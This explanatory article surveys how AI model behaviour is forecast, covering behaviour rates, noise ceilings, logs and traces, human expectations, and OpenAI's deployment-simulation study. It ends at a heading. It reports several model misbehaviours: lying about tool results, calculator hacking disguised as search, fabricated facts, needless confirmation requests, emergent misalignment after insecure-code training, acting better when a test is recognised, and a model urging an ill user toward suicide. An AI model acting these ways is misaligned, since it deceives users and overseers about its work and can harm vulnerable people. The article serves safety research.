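# Predicting what an AI system will do before it answers, and explaining it from logs and internal traces

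## What is being predicted, and what records does a model leave?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it produces an answer one small piece at a time, selecting each piece partly at random. Developers train these models on very large bodies of text rather than writing rules for their behaviour, so nobody can read the source code to find out what a model will do with a request for medical advice or with access to a company's files. People therefore need other ways to predict a model's likely behaviour before it produces any output, and to explain surprising behaviour afterwards.

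Forecasters can draw on five main sources: their own judgement, past conversations, the numbers the model computes internally, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the model's statements about itself. People who try to explain behaviour afterwards work from stored records. Interpretability research, which tries to establish what a model's internal numbers represent, could help with both prediction and explanation, though researchers disagree about how much it adds to observing inputs and outputs.

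### One request, step by step

gpt-oss-120b is a useful example because OpenAI published its weights, the learned numbers that define the model, so anyone with the hardware can inspect each step of its computation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes a sample request in which a system message gives the date and sets reasoning effort to low, a developer message describes one function for looking up the weather, and the user asks what the weather is like in SF.

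Software first cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary of 201,088 entries. The model then processes the whole prompt in one pass. Each token becomes a vector, here a list of 2,880 numbers, which passes through 36 layers. The running vector at each token position, which every layer reads and adds to, is the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) writes the process as

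h₀ = Embedding(x), hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

where x is the sequence of tokens, hₗ is the residual stream as it enters layer l, and aₗ and mₗ are the two things the layer adds. The first, from the attention part, draws on the current position and all earlier ones. The second, from a small network called an MLP, uses the current position alone, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. Because layers only add, a researcher can subtract the vector before a layer from the vector after it and get exactly what that layer contributed. All the numbers that the network computes on the way, the residual stream included, are its activations.

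After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score for each vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then samples a token, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. The process then repeats. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens sampled before it.

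In the weather example, the model first writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes a final answer or action. Here it is one short sentence about needing to use a function. The model then writes a function call with San Francisco as the location. Once a result comes back, it can write the final answer for the user. OpenAI's format marks the reasoning, the call and the answer as separate channels. A rollout is one complete sampled run from a given prompt.

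Operators can reduce the role of chance by lowering a setting called temperature, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that even at zero, hosted models do not reliably give the same answer to the same prompt. The lab, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, traces most of this to varying server load, which changes how many requests the machine processes together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that removes this variation. It accepts a seed with each request, so it can repeat even a random-looking run, at an average slowdown of about 34%. Most forecasters don't have the seed or access to such a server.

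### Agents, and the four moments for a forecast

An agent is a model inside a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program, or harness, sends the prompt to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a command that lists files, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This continues until the model writes an ordinary message to the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls. Each pass through the loop repeats everything in the weather example with a longer prompt.

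There are four points in this process at which a forecast is possible, and the information grows from one to the next.

| Moment | What a forecaster can use |
|---|---|
| Before any run | The prompt or a description of the task, past conversations, the developer's documentation, human judgement, the model's answers to questions about itself |
| After the pass over the prompt, before the first token | The above, plus activations at every layer and prompt position, and the probabilities for the first token |
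| During reasoning | The above, plus the chain of thought so far and its activations |
| Before an agent's next action | The above, plus earlier tool calls and their results, and the proposed call if the harness holds it back |

At the second moment, the model has processed the prompt but has not begun sampling. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) forecasts either the average of the later activations or their full distribution, because one prompt still leads to many different answers. Researchers often take activations from the last prompt position, where the model calculates its first output token, and feed them to a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from them.

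The third moment can last a long time, since OpenAI's customer guide *Reasoning models* says a model may write anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The fourth exists because a model cannot delete a file by itself. It writes a request for the deletion, and a person or program can step in before the harness carries it out. Forecasting before the run is harder for agents than for chatbots, because the forecaster must guess what the tools will return as well as what the model will do with it.

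### Behaviour as a rate

Because one prompt can lead to different outcomes, "will the model refuse?" often has no yes-or-no answer. The sensible target is a behaviour rate, the share of repeated rollouts in which a defined behaviour occurs. Let B(p, r) be 1 if response r to prompt p shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. For S sampled responses,

rate(p) = [B(p, r₁) + B(p, r₂) + … + B(p, r_S)] / S

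For a set of prompts, the rate of a behaviour is its average probability across the set. A judge, often another language model, has to decide what counts as the behaviour. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) therefore includes the judge's interpretation in the probability. Changing the judge can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

A model given the same prompt several times often shows a behaviour in some responses but not in others. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, sampled ten responses per prompt from open reasoning models on six test sets, which covered behaviours such as refusal and siding with a user who was in the wrong. Between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes, depending on the model and test set. The models had at most 32 billion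 parameters, so this range may not hold for the largest systems. For the models tested, the percentages are probably too low, because ten responses can miss a rare behaviour. A behaviour with a true rate of 5% fails to appear in ten responses about 60% of the time.

An average over prompts can also hide how predictable a model is on individual prompts, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. Suppose two models each refuse half of all requests, but one always refuses the same prompts while the other refuses every prompt with 50% probability. A forecaster could in principle predict whether the first model will refuse any given prompt, but could do no better than chance on the second.

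### The noise ceiling

Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt in 70% of runs, and a forecaster knows this figure exactly. Their best guess for the next run is "refusal", and it will be right 70% of the time. A finer measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over cases, where lower is better. The expected score of this forecaster, who states 0.7, is

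0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Nobody can expect a better score than 0.21 without knowing how the random draws will fall. A forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30, and an uninformed forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Knowing the exact probability therefore improves on the uninformed forecast by only 0.04 on this prompt.

In general, if the true rate is p and the forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The second term is the forecaster's own error, and the first is noise that remains however good the forecaster. *Vision Is Not Overhead* (2026), a paper about speeding up models that handle images and text, proves the same split for squared error generally. The best score a perfect predictor could reach, given random sampling and measurement error, is the noise ceiling. (With a Brier score it is strictly a floor, but the name has stuck.)

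Neuroscientists also use the term "noise ceiling", because noisy recordings limit how well any model can match brain data. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to estimate it: it shows whether there is room for improvement, and it makes scores from different benchmarks comparable. Both reasons apply to forecasts of AI behaviour. Their warning that existing estimators put the ceiling too low in various settings might apply too, in which case a method that appears to have reached the ceiling could still be improved.

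The lowest achievable error depends on whether the task is to predict a single run or the rate across runs. Even a forecaster who knows the true rate will have some error when scored against a measured rate, because the measurement is noisy. For a 70% rate estimated from ten independent runs, the expected squared error is 0.21 / 10, or 0.021, compared with 0.21 for a single run. Scores against rates are therefore not comparable with scores against single runs, even when both are called "prediction error".

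### Ranking, calibration and baselines

Many studies instead report AUROC, the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to wrong and right answers, where 0.5 means random ranking and 1 means perfect separation.

AUROC also has a noise ceiling, which can be low. If half the prompts have a 70% refusal rate, half have a 30% rate, and each prompt is run once, a forecaster who knows every rate exactly would get an AUROC of only 0.70. A reader could easily mistake that score for the result of a mediocre method.

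AUROC depends only on how a forecaster ranks the cases, so halving every probability does not change it. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match what happens, so that the behaviour occurs in about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability. Calibration is not sufficient either. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) notes that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy can be perfectly calibrated without helping to tell one case from another.

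Every result needs a baseline, the score of some simple alternative. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of cases, for example, always answering "no" is right 95% of the time. Kortukov and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing and with the dataset's average rate, which is a fair minimum. A method that reads activations should also beat a predictor that sees only the prompt's text, since otherwise access to the internals hasn't improved the prediction.

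### Predicting, detecting and explaining

Suppose a model refuses 70% of the requests that contain the word "kill", including harmless ones about how to kill a frozen computer process. A support team can predict next month's refusal rate from last month's count without knowing why the model refuses. A program that searches finished replies for apologies can detect refusals after they happen, but it cannot explain them. An engineer who replaces "kill" with "stop" and sees the rate fall to almost zero has found a cause. She still cannot tell whether the model will refuse the next "kill" request, or use her finding to identify the refusals among a million stored replies.

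The same distinctions appear in real systems. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) confirmed by reading that models were refusing in cybersecurity test runs, then searched the runs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search missed clear refusals because the models worded them in such varied ways. Kortukov and colleagues found that probes trained to recognise a behaviour in finished answers were markedly worse at predicting it from earlier text. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a model to forecast another model's behaviour from that model's reasoning text, without first extracting any explanation.

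Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what caused the output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a human or a language model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness by how much a model's explanation improves a second model's predictions of the first model's answers to related questions.

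That is a practical measure, but an explanation can help an observer predict the model's behavior without being faithful to its cause. If the model in the example explained that it avoids violent topics, an observer would correctly predict many refusals of "kill" requests, even though the real trigger was a single word. Conversely, a perfectly faithful account made of thousands of internal numbers would be useless to most observers.

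### Logs, transcripts and internal traces

A log is a time-stamped record of events around the model, such as prompts, outputs, tool calls, versions and settings. The developer or the company that deploys the model normally holds it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that both store complete inputs and outputs by default, with timestamps and identifiers for the session and the model, and notes that some keep this data only for limited periods. Logs don't have to take up much storage. The recorder in *CascadeLedger* (2026), an auditing tool for systems that chain language models, wrote 1,168 bytes per request, not counting text already in the cache. A log can show that a particular version of a model deleted a file at 14:03, but it doesn't contain the computation that led to the deletion.

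A transcript is the ordered text of one run, including messages, tool calls, results and, if someone kept it, the chain of thought. Dubois and colleagues use "log" for all of this, but the log and the transcript can be held by different people. Customers of hosted models usually have a transcript with much of the text missing. According to OpenAI's customer guide, they can get a summary of the reasoning and a token count, but not the raw text. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer sees about 14% of what the model wrote. Anthropic also returns only a summary, and on many models omits even that by default.

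Both companies can give customers the reasoning in encrypted form to send back with their next request. For OpenAI customers who have opted out of data retention, Bolin writes, the company keeps the decryption key but not the data, so neither side alone has a readable copy. Long agent runs lose more of the record, because the harness replaces old material with a shorter substitute when the prompt gets too long. With open weights, the operator can keep the full chain of thought, but the transcript still omits the internal computation and every answer the model might have sampled but did not.

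An internal trace is a stored record of activations from a run. Only someone who runs the weights can make one, which for most commercial models means the developer or a host it has authorised. Access to the weights separates black-box work, which uses only inputs and outputs, from white-box work, which also uses weights and activations.

Traces are large. For gpt-oss-120b, storing one residual-stream vector per layer at two bytes per number takes 36 × 2,880 × 2 bytes, or about 207 kilobytes, per token. A request of 1,261 tokens, the total in OpenAI's sample response, would take about 261 megabytes, more than 200,000 times the size of the *CascadeLedger* record. Researchers therefore limit what they store. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) stored about two terabytes, but kept only averages for most of its material and prompt-by-prompt neuron data for only part of it.

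Storing everything may be unnecessary. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that anyone with the weights can recompute one layer's activations from those of the layer before. By the same logic, anyone with the exact tokens and weights can rebuild a trace later, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The trace can't be rebuilt from a summary of the reasoning or with a newer version of the model.

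The only evidence in a trace of whether a tool call succeeded comes from text returned to the model. The numbers in a trace are also unlabeled, so identifying which of them caused a refusal requires further experiments.

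## How well do people anticipate what a model will do?

People who give a language model a task are predicting, usually without noticing, that its answer will be good enough to use. They base this prediction on what they have seen the model do before. For example, someone who watches a model solve a university physics problem will probably trust it with school arithmetic, but will have learned little about how it handles Japanese literature.

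Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the human generalisation function. Write b(x | f) for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. Once the person has seen the model's answer to another question, x′, the belief becomes b(x | x′, f). The function is whatever rule takes people to that second number, and the revision is

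Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

If someone gives a model a 60% chance of correctly answering a question about metabolism, then sees it get a chemistry question wrong and lowers that estimate to 40%, Δ is −0.20.

### Learning from a single answer

Vafa and colleagues measured these revisions with a survey on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements.

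For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and older language model, to pick out pairs that were likely to cause a revision, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. On 492 new pairs, each judged by at least eight people, BERT predicted revisions with an AUROC of 0.81. A baseline that used only whether the model had got the earlier question right scored 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised that to 0.69. So people respond to the content of the questions as well as the task they come from.

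The 0.81 is probably too high for ordinary pairs. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that BERT had ranked most likely to change people's beliefs and the rest from the 1% it had ranked least likely, so they are easier to tell apart. The score also measures how well people's belief changes can be predicted, and people can revise their beliefs consistently while still being consistently wrong about the model.

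People are more likely to revise their expectations after a wrong answer than after a right one. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT's estimates of the chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

### How a better model can do worse

A model's usefulness depends on how many questions it can answer and on which questions people give it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models and a user who needs help with mathematics.

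Suppose a user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but gets every single-variable question wrong. On any fixed exam, B scores at least as well as A. After trying both for a few minutes, the user has seen A fail at calculus, and gives it only the arithmetic questions. But the user has also seen B solve a hard calculus problem, and so trusts it with all 300 questions, including the single-variable ones it gets wrong.

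| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer, out of 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Questions the user hands over | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong answers the user receives | 0 | 100 |
| Share of answers that are right | 100% | 67% |
| Net value if a wrong answer costs half what a right one is worth | 100 | 150 |
| Net value if a wrong answer costs nine times what a right one is worth | 100 | −700 |

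B is the better choice when mistakes do little harm, but a disastrous one when they do serious harm. The user understood how A would behave but misjudged B, and the more harmful a mistake is, the more that misjudgment matters.

A careful user can require more confidence before giving a model a question. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right one does good, it makes sense to do so only when the user's confidence that the model will answer correctly is at least α / (1 + α), which is 90% when α is nine. This rule screens out questions the user has doubts about, but a user who is 95% sure that B can do the single-variable calculus will still give it those questions, even if B gets them wrong.

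Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing each model's answers with the beliefs that BERT estimated people would hold. They scored the match from 0 to 1, giving wrong answers more weight at higher thresholds. GPT-4 scored highest at thresholds of 50% (0.569) and 90%. At 99%, it scored lowest (0.379), while Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored highest (0.392).

That reversal is the study's best-known result, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the other results. The models' scores at 99% span only 0.013, the scores are estimates from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and nobody in the study actually delegated anything. The logic of the example still holds, but the claim that larger models really were worse to rely on in high-stakes work needs more support.

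After seeing Llama-2 70B answer an economics question about saving and spending, participants became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the problem wrong. The same model correctly tracked which position each player held in a football team, then failed an almost identically worded puzzle.

### Do errors fall where people expect them?

Those failures look strange because most people assume that anyone who can do a hard task can do an easy one. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested how far that assumption holds for 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a list.

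The researchers first asked people how hard the questions were, and used the replies to estimate the percentage of people who would fail each one. For example, they estimated that 35% would fail to add 24,427 and 7,120, and that 97% would fail to unscramble a sixteen-letter word. They then asked the models each question in 15 different wordings and graded about 4.2 million answers.

How hard a question is for people was, on average, a good guide to whether a model would get it right. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for nearly every model and task. But almost no level of difficulty was low enough for a user to stop worrying about errors. No LLaMA model got 60% of even the easiest questions right, after adjusting for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions and still got many easy ones wrong, although it was almost perfect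 on the easier science questions. Zhou and colleagues describe users who see a model add numbers of 50 digits or more, start to treat it as a calculator, and then find that it fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds when they type the same sum with a plus sign.

The models' failures also became harder to notice. Early models often produced text that plainly wasn't an answer, so users could see at once that they had failed. After developers trained models to follow instructions, correct answers and plausible wrong ones replaced these non-answers, and GPT-4 hardly ever declined to answer.

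This leaves more of the checking to the reader. In a second study, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' outputs and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect, a non-answer or unsure. Participants accepted wrong answers so often that the researchers found very few areas where it was safe to rely on them to catch errors. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking takes seconds. Participants did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though the models made more mistakes. Evidently they could see that a question was hard and still accept a wrong answer to it. Most participants were not experts, and experts would presumably catch more errors in their own fields.

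Neither study's percentages should be applied to today's models or users. Both studies tested models that are now outdated. The most capable was GPT-4, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning. A current model that works through a sum in writing, or runs a calculator, is unlikely to get 3913 plus 92 wrong. However, in an online document published alongside the paper, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These hand-picked examples show that the problem persisted after GPT-4, but not how often it occurs. People may have changed as well, since many have had years of practice with these systems.

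### Researchers' own forecasts

Researchers know far more than survey participants about how models are made, but they forecast poorly in the best-documented test of whether this knowledge helps them predict what a model will do. Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI, describes the experiment in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. He and his colleagues gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on programming answers that contained security holes the user had not asked for and the model did not mention. The retrained model then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

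Before publishing their finding of emergent misalignment, the researchers asked other people to predict the result, without revealing that they already had a surprising one. The respondents did not expect it, and a follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, describes them as experts who found it highly unexpected. Evans knows of no theory that had predicted it.

He also calls it a "little survey", and it covers only one result, which the team had good reason to find surprising. The survey shows that experts can completely miss a large effect. It is very little evidence of how often they do, because researchers rarely poll their colleagues about experiments that turn out as expected.

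Someone who predicted the headline result would also have needed to predict when it would occur. The misalignment vanished when the researchers removed the security holes from the training data. It mostly vanished when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, say for a computer security class. Weaker models showed much less of it, and even GPT-4o sometimes gave a misaligned answer and sometimes a normal one to the same question. Evans suggests that a model may learn to be malicious in general more easily than to be malicious only when writing Python. He adds that nobody has a full explanation.

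Developers can be surprised by their own models in the same way. Evans says that Anthropic trained internal models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure dangerous abilities. These models turned out to be somewhat misaligned in their own right, which Anthropic had not intended and did not at first realise.

Models without such special training can behave just as oddly. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue released by the research group Transluce, documents more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. When a user asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash in English about an overcrowded lifeboat, it replied in Russian. Another model, Inkling, made a sexual advance when a user asked about cleaning kitchen tiles. Other replies were dangerous. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, told a seriously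 ill user that he should end his life to spare his family the expense.

The team found these cases by automated search. One method used the models' internals to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and the other generated and tested large numbers of prompts. A judge model then answered a list of yes-or-no questions to decide whether the behaviour had occurred. People had to correct the lists several times because the search kept finding loopholes. Under an early version, for example, advice to put ice on the skin counted as encouragement to self-harm. The team then ran the prompts many times to estimate how often each behaviour occurred, which ranged from 1% of responses to nearly all of them.

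The catalogue doesn't measure how well people can guess a model's reply from the prompt, though reading it would make most people doubt that anyone can do it well. A language model ranked the entries by how surprising or dangerous they were, and no human was asked to forecast any of them. The team also went looking for strange behaviour, so the number of entries doesn't show how often an ordinary user would run into it.

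A proper test would score every forecast for a large set of experiments, including those with unsurprising results. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, did this with language models as the forecasters. They took working programs for eight small machine-learning competitions and had three models propose 288 changes, half meant to improve the score and half meant to look sensible but lower it. They ran each change once and asked five models to predict the new score.

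Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of the change for 82% of ideas. Always guessing "worse" would have been right about 57% of the time. It was less accurate about the size of the change. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49), and like the other four models, it underestimated large effects. For some ideas, every model involved was wrong. For example, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change intended to make a dog-breed identification program worse, and Opus 5.5 predicted that the program's score would fall substantially, but it rose substantially.

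Bansal and colleagues had no human forecasters, so we don't know whether an experienced researcher would have done better or worse than Opus 5.5. They also ran each idea only once, so the noise ceiling is unknown. Predicting a dog-breed classifier's score is also a much narrower task than predicting how a retrained chatbot will respond to a question about dinner guests.

### Why people get it wrong, and when they don't

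At least three different things are going wrong in these cases, and they call for different remedies.

People expect a model to find the same questions easy or hard that humans do. A student who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, because students learn that first, but a model's abilities need not develop in that order. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that human difficulty is a useful rough guide to a model's performance, but that it misleads people when they assume the model will get easy questions right. They can avoid this mistake by checking the model's record on easy questions.

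People also see too few examples to predict reliably what a model will do, even if they have no misconceptions about it. Most users try a prompt once, and a rare behaviour can easily fail to appear even in ten responses. More sampling helps, but only with prompts that somebody thinks to try.

Most users also know almost nothing about how a model was trained. Someone chatting with the retrained GPT-4o could easily have seen only normal answers and had no reason to suspect what it had learned from insecure code. Knowing the training data is not enough, though. The people Evans and his colleagues surveyed must have known roughly what the training was in order to predict its result, and they still got it wrong. They lacked a reliable theory of what a model learns from its data, and more examples of its ordinary conversation would not have given them one.

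People also forecast well in some situations. The earliest models were so reliably bad at arithmetic that nobody used them for it, so nobody was misled. Anagrams are also safe, because anyone can check the answer. The participants in Vafa and colleagues' survey had an unusually hard task, because they saw one answer from a model they could not identify, without its explanations or any interpretability tool. The survey left open what happens when people see many answers.

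People could probably use simple statistics to predict very well how a model will do on a narrow, repeated task. Suppose a bookkeeper uses a model to read the totals off invoices and has checked 200 of them, of which 190 were right. Her best estimate of the chance that the next one will be right is 95%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. She can make this estimate without knowing how the model works, but the next invoices need to resemble the last ones and the model needs to stay the same. She should also keep her instructions the same, given how much a change of wording could matter in Zhou and colleagues' tests. When the developer replaces the model with a new version, she has to guess how much of her record still applies.

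## Can past conversations forecast how a new model will behave?

The bookkeeper could make a much better guess about a new version of her model if she kept her 200 invoices and ran the new version on them before switching. OpenAI does something similar with old ChatGPT conversations and calls the method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested it with data from four of the company's models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

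### Replaying old conversations

Suppose someone asks GPT-5.2 to plan a trip to Lisbon, gets an itinerary, and then asks for cheaper hotels. OpenAI can delete GPT-5.2's reply to that last message and have GPT-5.4 answer it instead. The conversation up to and including the user's message is called the prefix. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep the prefix of each one and delete everything after it.
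2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, then freeze the grader for each, which here is a fixed prompt to GPT-5 Thinking.
5. Count how often each behaviour occurs in the new replies. That rate is the forecast.
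6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying details. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concerned misconduct by the model, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

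Real conversations also don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with a real user, which would make the forecast too optimistic. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations.

### How good were the forecasts?

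The method's strongest result is in predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the baseline. The baseline, which OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, consists of prompts from past conversations that had already made a model misbehave. It covers only harmful content, so the comparison is limited to harmful content too.

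Those percentages are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13 cases. Three of the baseline's six misses were ties, which the researchers counted as wrong. The ties occurred because no model had failed any of the extremism prompts. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the baseline 7 times. Some of the rates also come from very few conversations. GPT-5.1's extremism rate of 2 per 100,000 amounts to about four conversations in a sample of about 200,000. The simulation still looks better, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

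The simulation also forecasts how often each behaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that 60 such forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale and a median error of a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because lying about tools is far more common than extremism in every recent model, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly with the outcome. The published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

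These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

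Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to a test of whether the simulation beats the assumption that nothing will change. If K of N real replies show a behaviour and the forecast rate is q, the forecast's score is

−[K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)] / N

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the old rates on 11 of 20 behaviours, but slightly worse on average. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, nowhere near the 0.05 that researchers usually require, so there is no evidence of an overall gain. A few common behaviours dominate this average. A large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancels a large loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of what remains.

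The simulation had a smaller error than the forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly because a forecast of no change must do badly on behaviours that changed. The pattern also doesn't help a developer much before release, because nobody yet knows which behaviours will change by that much. The researchers did not test another simple baseline, the average behaviour of several other models.

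OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the team registered only the first set before the release, on 6 March 2026. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The researchers openly report this, along with an error they noticed later. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse guide than they were. Correcting this raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

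### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser tool to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that their audit of simulated conversations would have caught this before release. This is the method's most encouraging discovery, although calculator hacking was also the behaviour it forecast least accurately. It was the only significant new kind of misconduct they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so the discovery is a single success, found in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour.

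For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it more than tripled.

The researchers traced such errors by running one more simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own real conversations. This separates two sources of error:

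forecast / observed = (rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes / rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes / observed)

The first bracket is the prefix error, which arises because people use the new model differently. Both of its rates come from simulations of GPT-5.4, so they differ only in the conversations. The second bracket is the environment error. It compares the simulation with the live product, using the same model and the same source of conversations. The two errors can cancel out, for example if old prefixes halve the rate and the simulation doubles it.

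Flaws in the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but this can only be tested with another release.

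Prefix error may be harder to remove. The GPT-5 models resemble one another, so people probably used them in similar ways, but a model with major new abilities would attract requests that the old logs don't contain. Even for the same model, rates typically varied more from week to week than they did between one model and the next. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models could explain some of this variation. The researchers now think using only the most recent conversations might work better than sampling from a whole deployment.

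### Simulating tools

Agents are harder to replay than chats because the simulation also has to supply what their tools return. Nobody can fully recreate a company's systems as they were during the original conversation, and running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the results of tool calls in about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's employees. To make the results realistic, they gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a GPT-5.4-based judge one real and one simulated ending to the same run. The judge picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these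 aids and 49.5% when it had them. Random guessing would give 50%.

A simulation can fool a judge and still get the rates of misconduct wrong. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, its rates of misconduct were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. This is a favourable case because the simulator can copy results from the original run whenever the model repeats a command. The simulator has less to copy when a new model approaches the task differently.

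### A version for outside auditors

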